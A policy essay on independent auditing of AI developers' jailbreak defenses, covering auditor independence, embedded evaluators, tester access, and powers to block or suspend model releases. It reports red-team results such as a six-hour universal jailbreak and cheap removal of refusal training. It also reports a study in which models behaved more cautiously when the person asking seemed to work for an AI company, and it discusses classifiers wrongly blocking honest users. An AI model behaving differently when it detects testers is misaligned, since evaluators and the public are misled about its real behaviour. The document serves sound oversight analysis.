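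This does not make the scale wrong. The companies receive most reports of jailbreaks, and they know better than most outsiders how much effort it takes to use one. They also produced a draft within weeks, when, as Anthropic pointed out, governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Software makers also help run CVSS, through FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains it, but FIRST includes teams from governments and universities as well, which have no product to protect.

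Techzine worries that the leading companies will set rules that suit themselves and that smaller or foreign developers will have to follow. The scale gives some grounds for this worry. It rates attacks on a defense but has no entry for honest users whom the defense turns away, though security professionals who need these models for their work have complained about this. The scale also has no pass mark. Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that someone is using to devastating effect against a power grid, but it does not name a score at which it would withdraw a model.

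A company that applies the scale to its own product can also score it generously. An AI Frontiers article, co-written by someone who searches for jailbreaks, describes testers' complaints that developers dispute the severity of reported flaws and decide alone how long to take to fix them. Such disputes will depend on the score for capability gain, which also requires the most access to measure, since somebody has to compare the jailbroken model with an unprotected version. The companies could keep drafting the scale if an outside body did that measurement and published the score.

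Outsiders have already written one standard with a pass mark. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published alongside its leaderboard, sets out the attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI based its tests on more than 60 publicly documented techniques and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. It calls the standard deliberately modest because other developers already know how to stop the attacks it covers.

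A regulator could adopt a minimum like this fairly quickly, because failing it is hard to excuse. It would not have resolved the argument over Fable 5, in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. For a model that clears the minimum, someone still has to choose a figure like Clymer and colleagues' *T* and decide how many wrongful refusals to accept to stay under it.

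## Whether outside reviewers can be independent and see enough

An outside laboratory can't measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities unless the developer supplies an unprotected version of the model. The laboratory also has to be willing to publish bad results, even though the developer may decide whether to give it more work. A reviewer without this access or the freedom to publish adds little to the developer's own review, and may do harm by making a weak defense look well tested.

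### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors who want another contract have a reason to be lenient, and they can do this without lying. They can attack a classifier for two weeks instead of six, use the developer's own list of harmful requests, or rate a serious jailbreak as moderate. The developer can also ask several firms how they would run the test and hire the one whose method is least likely to find anything.

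Some of the best evidence on reviewers' independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and a suspicious number of readings came out just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two other economists randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund contributed. Emissions readings are also easier to recheck than attempts to break a chatbot.

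AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue, and a regulator could assign each of them a qualified auditor. A developer could not then punish a harsh report by withholding the next contract. Someone other than the developers would need to appoint the fund's managers, who might otherwise become lenient themselves.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined, so that they are less tempted to go easy on a future employer. A similar rule for AI auditors would make qualified auditors harder to find, because many of the people who know how to attack a leading model have worked for a developer or might like to.

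### Accenture at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted these "embedded evaluators" to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

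Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models and test their safeguards, among other things. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its models, along with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture presumably earns more when its clients use Claude. If its testers reported that a hidden line in an email could easily hijack Claude, they might reduce their colleagues' sales.

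On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on how independent embedded evaluators should be. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture's joint business group is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggests. The conditions would still let a developer pay its evaluator a fixed fee, and the decision to renew the contract might depend on the findings.

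When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also argued that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, and that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help with prompt injection and wrongful refusals. A consulting company of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend on one client's fees, but unlike a testing laboratory, it has a stake in Claude's reputation.

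In October, Anthropic published four conditions for evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, independence means having no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator on Anthropic's payroll might not meet that condition.

METR has a better claim to independence, since it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Six of its staff now work inside Anthropic. David Sacks and other critics still doubt its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and pooled funding would not remove such ties.

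### The right to redact

Evaluators also have to be free to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026, weeks after both had promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

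The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 give METR considerable freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. METR alone is in the top tier, and the others have less freedom. Those in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the lowest tier cannot. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs the company's permission to publish any criticisms from its review of what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons.

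In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety." This seems too strict for reviews of defenses, because a report that printed a working jailbreak before the developer had fixed it would help attackers. But readers can safely learn how many hours the jailbreak took to find and whether it still works. A developer that redacted those facts would mainly be protecting its reputation. Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question."

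Evaluators may also soften a report themselves. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, changed the tone and emphasis of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost."

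A pooled fund wouldn't have helped METR here, because METR stood to lose access rather than funding. A legal right to enter would help more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. Such a law could create that right if it also stopped developers from choosing their evaluators.

### Badges, desks and Friday drinks

Working inside a company creates another conflict. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy staff drinks on Friday night and then find it hard to criticize people who are almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," where evaluators come to see things as the company does.

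Bank supervisors have had trouble staying independent of the banks they review. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work, and he found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Anthropic concedes that the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank examiners is imperfect.

Regular rotation would help, and so would having colleagues who had never worked at the company check the embedded team's conclusions. But Anthropic's confidentiality rules make such checks difficult. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what METR's embedded team is doing.

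The developers have also discussed having their employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both measures would protect trade secrets. But staff might say less to an evaluator if a colleague were watching, and an evaluator confined to one company could not try the same jailbreaks on a rival's model.

### What a tester can learn at each level of access

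Independent evaluators still need to see the defense. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. These access levels are separate from Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal about a defense |
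|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system's answers and refusals, with basic documentation | Whether a given attack works, and how often the system refuses harmless requests |
| Partial | Some internal signals, hidden instructions, limited retraining and details of the safeguards | How close a failed attack came, and how easily retraining removes the safeguards |
| Full | The model's weights, its training data and comprehensive internal documentation | Attacks computed from the model's inner workings, and signs of data poisoning |

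Testing with queries alone can mislead. Suppose chatbot A's model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 90% of the rest, while chatbot B's model refuses none and its classifier catches 99%. A tester who can only send queries will find that 1% of harmful requests succeed on either chatbot. But if an attacker finds a way around the classifier, 10% will succeed on chatbot A and all of them on chatbot B. A tester who can switch off the classifier will quickly see this difference.

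Partial access also saves testers time. A refusal looks the same whether an attack nearly worked or had no chance, but a tester who can see a classifier's score can tell which attempt to improve. This may partly explain why OpenAI's own testers had more success against Astra than outside firms with less access. Real attackers usually can't see these scores, so a fair report would give results with and without them.

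Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all. He argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with no documents. An engineer can explain which safeguards the team abandoned and which weakness worries them most.

OpenAI's arrangements restrict these conversations. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo can speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had known about a hole in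 a classifier for months, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined.

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, and thezvi argues that these brief pilots fall well short of it. The pilots also mostly examine whether models misbehave on their own, rather than whether customers can jailbreak them. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

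Anthropic gives METR more access, but METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. For a review of defenses, the lack of customer data may matter most. That data presumably includes conversations, and without them METR can't count how many real pharmacists or programmers a classifier blocks.

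Access is also of little use without time. OpenAI first offered the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

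Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice promise evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources." Hurel and colleagues point out that "sufficient access" has no agreed interpretation.

### Access as a security risk

Developers have some good reasons to limit outsiders' access. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts about the risks of giving evaluators access. Google supported the project, and the experts included people from leading AI companies. A dishonest evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, could copy a model, tamper with it, find a way past its safeguards, or learn enough to build a similar one. An honest evaluator might leave secret files where others can find them. An account that stays open after the evaluation ends also gives intruders more time to break in.

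For each kind of access, the study rates each danger as low, medium or high. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to alter a model's inner workings is the riskiest, because someone could remove a safeguard or plant a hidden weakness that affects every later user. Query access carries less risk overall but still rates high for jailbreaks. Access to the results of earlier evaluations rates high for accidental exposure, and a leaked list of known weaknesses would help attackers.

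These ratings are experts' judgments, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples don't involve evaluators. In the closest one, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023, and the model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to hand out copies of a model, but it doesn't show that evaluators leak more than employees do.

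Many of the study's remedies are ordinary security practice. Evaluators would examine a model's weights in a sealed environment that prevents copying, and their accounts would expire automatically. Developers would screen evaluators, limit their access to what the task requires and log their sessions. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches, and could protect good-faith research from legal claims.

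Some of these precautions could weaken the review. A developer that reads a tester's logs can see which attacks worked and train its classifier to block those exact attacks before the report appears. The report would then describe attacks that no longer work, while slightly different ones still got through. Need-to-know rules could also weaken the review, because the developer decides what the evaluator needs to know. An outside custodian could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak, which would preserve most of the security benefit.

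### Whether a model behaves normally for its testers

Even an evaluator with full access may not see how a system behaves for ordinary customers. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported giving leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. But when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

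Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models, so testers can't rely on the reasoning to detect such recognition.

Extra caution with known testers could make a chatbot look harder to jailbreak than it is, and more likely to refuse harmless requests. A small average effect can still matter when failures are rare. If a model complied with 1% of harmful requests from known testers and 1.5% from everyone else (invented figures), the gap would be only half a percentage point, but customers would get 50% more harmful answers than the tests predicted. Embedded evaluators may be especially prone to this problem because they use the company's own hardware and internal tools, and could easily look like employees to the model.

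Reviewers can check for the effect by running the same attacks under several identities, including an ordinary customer's. Chiodo would also sample a model's behavior when the model has no reason to expect a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Such sampling would also be difficult at Anthropic if evaluators can't see customers' conversations.

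Other researchers doubt that test results carry over well to real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from a test about settings it doesn't cover. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more when testers move from a single model to a whole system or a group of agents. This is a problem for reviewers of defenses, because customers buy whole systems.

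### The shortage of auditors

Few people are qualified to review an AI system's defenses. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. A team reviewing a chatbot's biology safeguards might need people who can train classifiers, people who can break them, and a biologist who can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

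METR's embedded team has six members. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell welcomes the arrangement but would treat it as a pilot.

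Nobody seems to have a good count of qualified auditors. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's figure of fewer than 200 people focused on AI safety, which looks too low because more than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter. The repeated reliance on one organization, METR, is more telling. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, took on an inquiry into incidents at Anthropic, tested Claude Opus 5.5, and has agreed to assess OpenAI's models while six METR staff work inside Anthropic.

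Independence is harder to enforce when evaluators are scarce. A regulator can't easily disqualify an evaluator for a conflict of interest if nobody can replace it, and strict cooling-off rules would shrink the pool further. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. Anthropic and Accenture's planned spending could train many more testers, but those testers would learn the job at companies with a stake in selling Claude.

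## Whether a reviewer should be able to stop a release

In April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model and published the card on April 23.

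The missing check mattered because the model was good at hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, which had no active defenders. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI did have other evidence that its updates had helped. Other outside red teams had attacked the cyber safeguards, and the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified from their work. The company's Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient. But blocking those jailbreaks does not show that the final version would block AISI's attack on the safeguards, or a variation on it.

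AISI had no legal power to demand a working version, a second test or a later launch date. Since the first attack took six hours, a retest might have taken only a few days once OpenAI had fixed the configuration. Waiting would probably have done customers little harm, but the decision belonged to OpenAI.

### Advising, publishing and blocking

Engineers are most likely to tell a reviewer about a defense's weak spots if the reviewer can only advise, because they know it can't cancel their launch. A company can also fix a hole on the day a tester reports it, without a hearing or a formal ruling. The main objection is that a company can follow the easier parts of the advice and ignore the rest. It might update a classifier, which takes some engineering time, but refuse to postpone a launch because it would lose revenue and perhaps a lead over a competitor. OpenAI changed its safeguards after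 AISI's test but did not wait for AISI to check the changes.

A company will find a reviewer's advice harder to ignore if the reviewer can publish the findings. A bank might put off connecting a model to its systems if it learns that experts broke the model in six hours and could not confirm the repair. The company still decides whether to release the model, so a mistaken reviewer can embarrass it but can't block a useful product.

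Publication does little for people who are not customers, however, and it can come too late. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed AISI's finding, but did so on release day, which left customers no time to act on it. Bad findings also may not change much. The news site Forkast reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. That model went on general sale too. A law could make publication more useful by requiring the findings and the developer's response to come out a week or two before the model.

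A reviewer who can block a release can protect people who never chose the product. Senator Brian Schatz pointed to companies' incentives in September 2026, when he asked whether those heading for the biggest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. The power to block would also affect testing. If OpenAI had needed AISI's approval to launch GPT-5.5, it would have had a strong reason to make sure AISI received a working version.

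The main objection to letting a reviewer block a release is that delay can also do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that the model is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. It warns that this chance may shrink as models get better at attacking. OpenAI makes money from broad access, and attackers also want to find flaws, but the argument is reasonable, because each week a reviewer holds back such a model leaves open some flaws that defenders could have fixed.

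Early access for trusted defenders is a partial answer. OpenAI has a program that lets verified security teams use abilities it withholds from the public. Its advisers on GPT-5.5 thought some advanced defensive work was too sensitive for general release but important for such teams. A large bank can join such a program fairly easily, but a small clinic with one part-time technician probably can't and has to wait for the public version.

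### The incentive to refuse

An official deciding whether to block a release could compare the harm that waiting prevents with the harm it causes. Waiting is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > *D*,

where *q* is how much the wait reduces the probability of a serious attack, *H* is the damage the attack would do, and *D* is the cost of the delay. Suppose a month of further work on the safeguards would reduce the probability of a $20 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points, and that defenders with the model could have prevented $50 million of break-ins during that month. (All these figures are invented.) The wait prevents $20 million of expected damage and costs $50 million, so the official should let the model out. If the work reduced the probability by a full percentage point, the wait would prevent $200 million of expected damage, and the official should block the release.

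In practice, the official has a personal reason to block the release in both cases. If somebody uses the released model in a terrible attack, there will be an inquiry, and the official's signature will be on the approval. Nobody will know which break-ins the model would have prevented if it stays in the laboratory. Economists have long made the same complaint about drug regulators, who face more criticism for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one.

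A deadline limits this tendency, but someone has to decide what happens when time runs out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposal that OpenAI published that June. It would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Khan points out that the requirement would then depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI were underfunded, it would keep missing its deadlines, and developers would release models unevaluated. If developers instead had to wait for the evaluation to finish, officials could block a model by doing nothing.

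About a week after OpenAI stated its position, Anthropic took a different one, proposing a testing system modeled on aviation regulation in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. Two days later the government used an export control order to take Anthropic's models off the market, without the agreed tests the company had in mind. A power to block releases is much easier to defend when developers know in advance which tests they must pass.

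### The GPT-5.6 delay

Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy.

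OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 with about 20 companies. It described the arrangement as voluntary and said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, which suggests tighter control. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the model further and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

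No law gave the White House the power to hold back OpenAI's model. But when officials asked OpenAI to delay the release, Anthropic's Fable 5 was still off the market under the export control order. Fortune (2026) contrasts the two cases, since Anthropic had no choice and OpenAI said it did. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. In effect, officials blocked a release for two weeks without having to give the reasons or offer the appeal that a legal power would normally require.

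The episode does show that a short delay is workable, since selected partners had the model throughout and two weeks is not long to wait for a new product. It is harder to tell what the delay achieved. On August 4, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration about its unpredictable oversight and its opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

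### The Senate bill

Warner tried to put review on a legal footing on September 29, 2026, the day the president signed the White House accord with AI companies. He asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
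- Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted federal standards to address the growing patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China.

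Forty-five days would have been ample for GPT-5.5. AISI could have found its jailbreak in the first week and OpenAI could have updated the safeguards, leaving a month to sort out the configuration and test again. The board could presumably have kept a model that failed an enforceable standard off the market. Cruz's concern about concentrated authority is still serious, because the same department had suspended Fable 5 that summer without publicly explaining why the bypass was so dangerous.

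Judges could help with that problem. An agency that wanted to stop a release could be required to persuade a judge within a few days, much as police must to get a search warrant. It could show secret evidence in private if necessary. The developer could answer, and the agency would have to explain why the delay was justified. Few judges know anything about jailbreaks, so they would need technical advisers who worked for neither side. But a judge could at least tell whether the agency had applied its own published standard.

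Cruz may not object in principle to a power to block releases. He was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have that power, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. If this was the same bill, Cruz and Warner mainly disagreed about who should use the power and what should happen to state laws. But on the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

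The Frontier Act, a House bill from July, would grant a narrower power. Licensed private organizations would assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That standard would prevent officials from blocking a release over a trivial jailbreak. It might also prevent them from acting in a case like GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards, where the danger was real but nobody could show that an attack was coming.

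### When to review a defense again

A review before release covers the system as it is at release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and published new safety results for an updated version in August. Its *Deployment safety* page lists two October documents about updates to GPT-6 Luna. If each update needed another 45 days of review, a model that changed every month would always be under review. A review law therefore has to define which changes count as a new model.

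A change that makes a system more dangerous should trigger a fresh review, such as retraining the model in a way that makes it better at hacking, or letting a chatbot run code when it could previously only write it. So should a change that weakens the defenses, such as relaxing a filter or giving the public a version that was limited to verified customers. A patch against a new jailbreak should go out immediately, with a check afterward that it works and doesn't block too many honest users. Advance approval of routine changes, which US medical device makers can get, would cover many of these changes.

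Some triggers come from outside the company. A system that has not changed becomes less safe when somebody posts a universal jailbreak for it online. Biometric Update reports that Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has told lawmakers that testing before release is important but not enough. He wants them to require reports of harm after release, so that government and the public can respond. A serious incident should reopen the review even if the developer believes it has already fixed the cause.

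A certificate could therefore lapse either on a fixed date or as soon as one of these events occurs. It should also name the exact version of the model and the settings of every safeguard. Otherwise a developer could get a certificate for one configuration and release another, perhaps by accident. AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 shows how easily the tested version and the released one can differ.

How long a certificate should last depends on how quickly attackers make progress. Suppose new universal jailbreaks for a system turn up at a steady rate, on average once every *m* days. The chance that nobody has found one after *t* days is

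*P* = *e*^(−*t*/*m*).

If *m* is 60 (an invented figure), the chance that a defense still holds is about 61% after 30 days, 22% after 90 days and 0.2% after a year. An annual certificate would be out of date for most of the year. A reviewer who wanted to be 80% sure that a defense still held would have to retest it about every 13 days. Nobody could do that by hand for every model, but automated attacks could run continuously and alert human testers when one succeeded. OpenAI says it does this for GPT-5.6. An outside reviewer could run a similar program with its own hidden attacks.

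A lapsed certificate should not always mean a shutdown, because hospitals and businesses may already depend on the model, and cutting them off can do more harm than the jailbreak. The developer could block the affected kind of request, send it to a weaker model, or limit the riskiest abilities to verified customers while it made repairs. Suspension would be for cases where these measures failed or the danger was too great to wait. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them or shut them down. Developers would also need to prepare the more limited measures in advance, and would probably use them far more often.

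### Releases that nobody can reverse

These options exist only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't patch that copy, monitor it or take it back. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it is cheap to remove. In 2023, researchers removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

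A reviewer of an open-weight release should assume that most of the defenses will disappear, and judge what the model can do without them. A few measures may last longer, such as leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, though someone with the right material and enough skill could teach it to the model later.

Wrongly allowing a release of weights is also a much worse mistake than wrongly delaying one, because the developer can publish delayed weights a month later but can't recall published ones. This suggests different rules for when a reviewer misses a deadline. A model that stays on the developer's own computers could be released without the review, because the government could still suspend it, but weights beyond a certain level of danger would have to wait.

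That level should be high, because open weights have benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building, and independent researchers can study its inner workings without asking permission. Blocking a release also achieves little if an equally capable model can already be downloaded. The case for deciding beforehand is strongest when the model would give attackers something new. Even then, the developer could first offer it as an online service for a few months and see what people tried to do with it. The reviewer would then have evidence from real use before deciding on a release that nobody could undo.

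### Who decides under each arrangement

Under most of the existing arrangements for general-purpose models, the developer decides on release and nobody formally certifies its defenses.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Who certifies | Who decides on release | Who can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies | Company staff, with outsiders they invite | The company | The company's executives | The company |
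| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | Nobody; the auditor assesses the controls | The company | The company |
| US testing by agreement (CAISI and the June 2026 order) | Government testers | Nobody | The company, sometimes under government pressure | The company; the government used export controls against Fable 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers | Nobody | The company | The company |
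| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | The auditor, but only for compliance with the law | The company | The company; the state can seek penalties |
| EU rules for the largest general-purpose models | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Nobody | The developer | The European Commission |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The maker, or a notified body in some cases | The maker, with a notified body's certificate in some cases | The maker, after the assessment | National authorities |
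| US medical devices | The maker and its testers; the FDA reviews their evidence | The FDA | The FDA | The FDA |
| Frontier Act (proposed) | Licensed private organizations | The same organizations | The company | The commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risks |
| Commons committee's plan (proposed) | AISI and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | The company, unless the new regulator delays or prohibits release | The new regulator |
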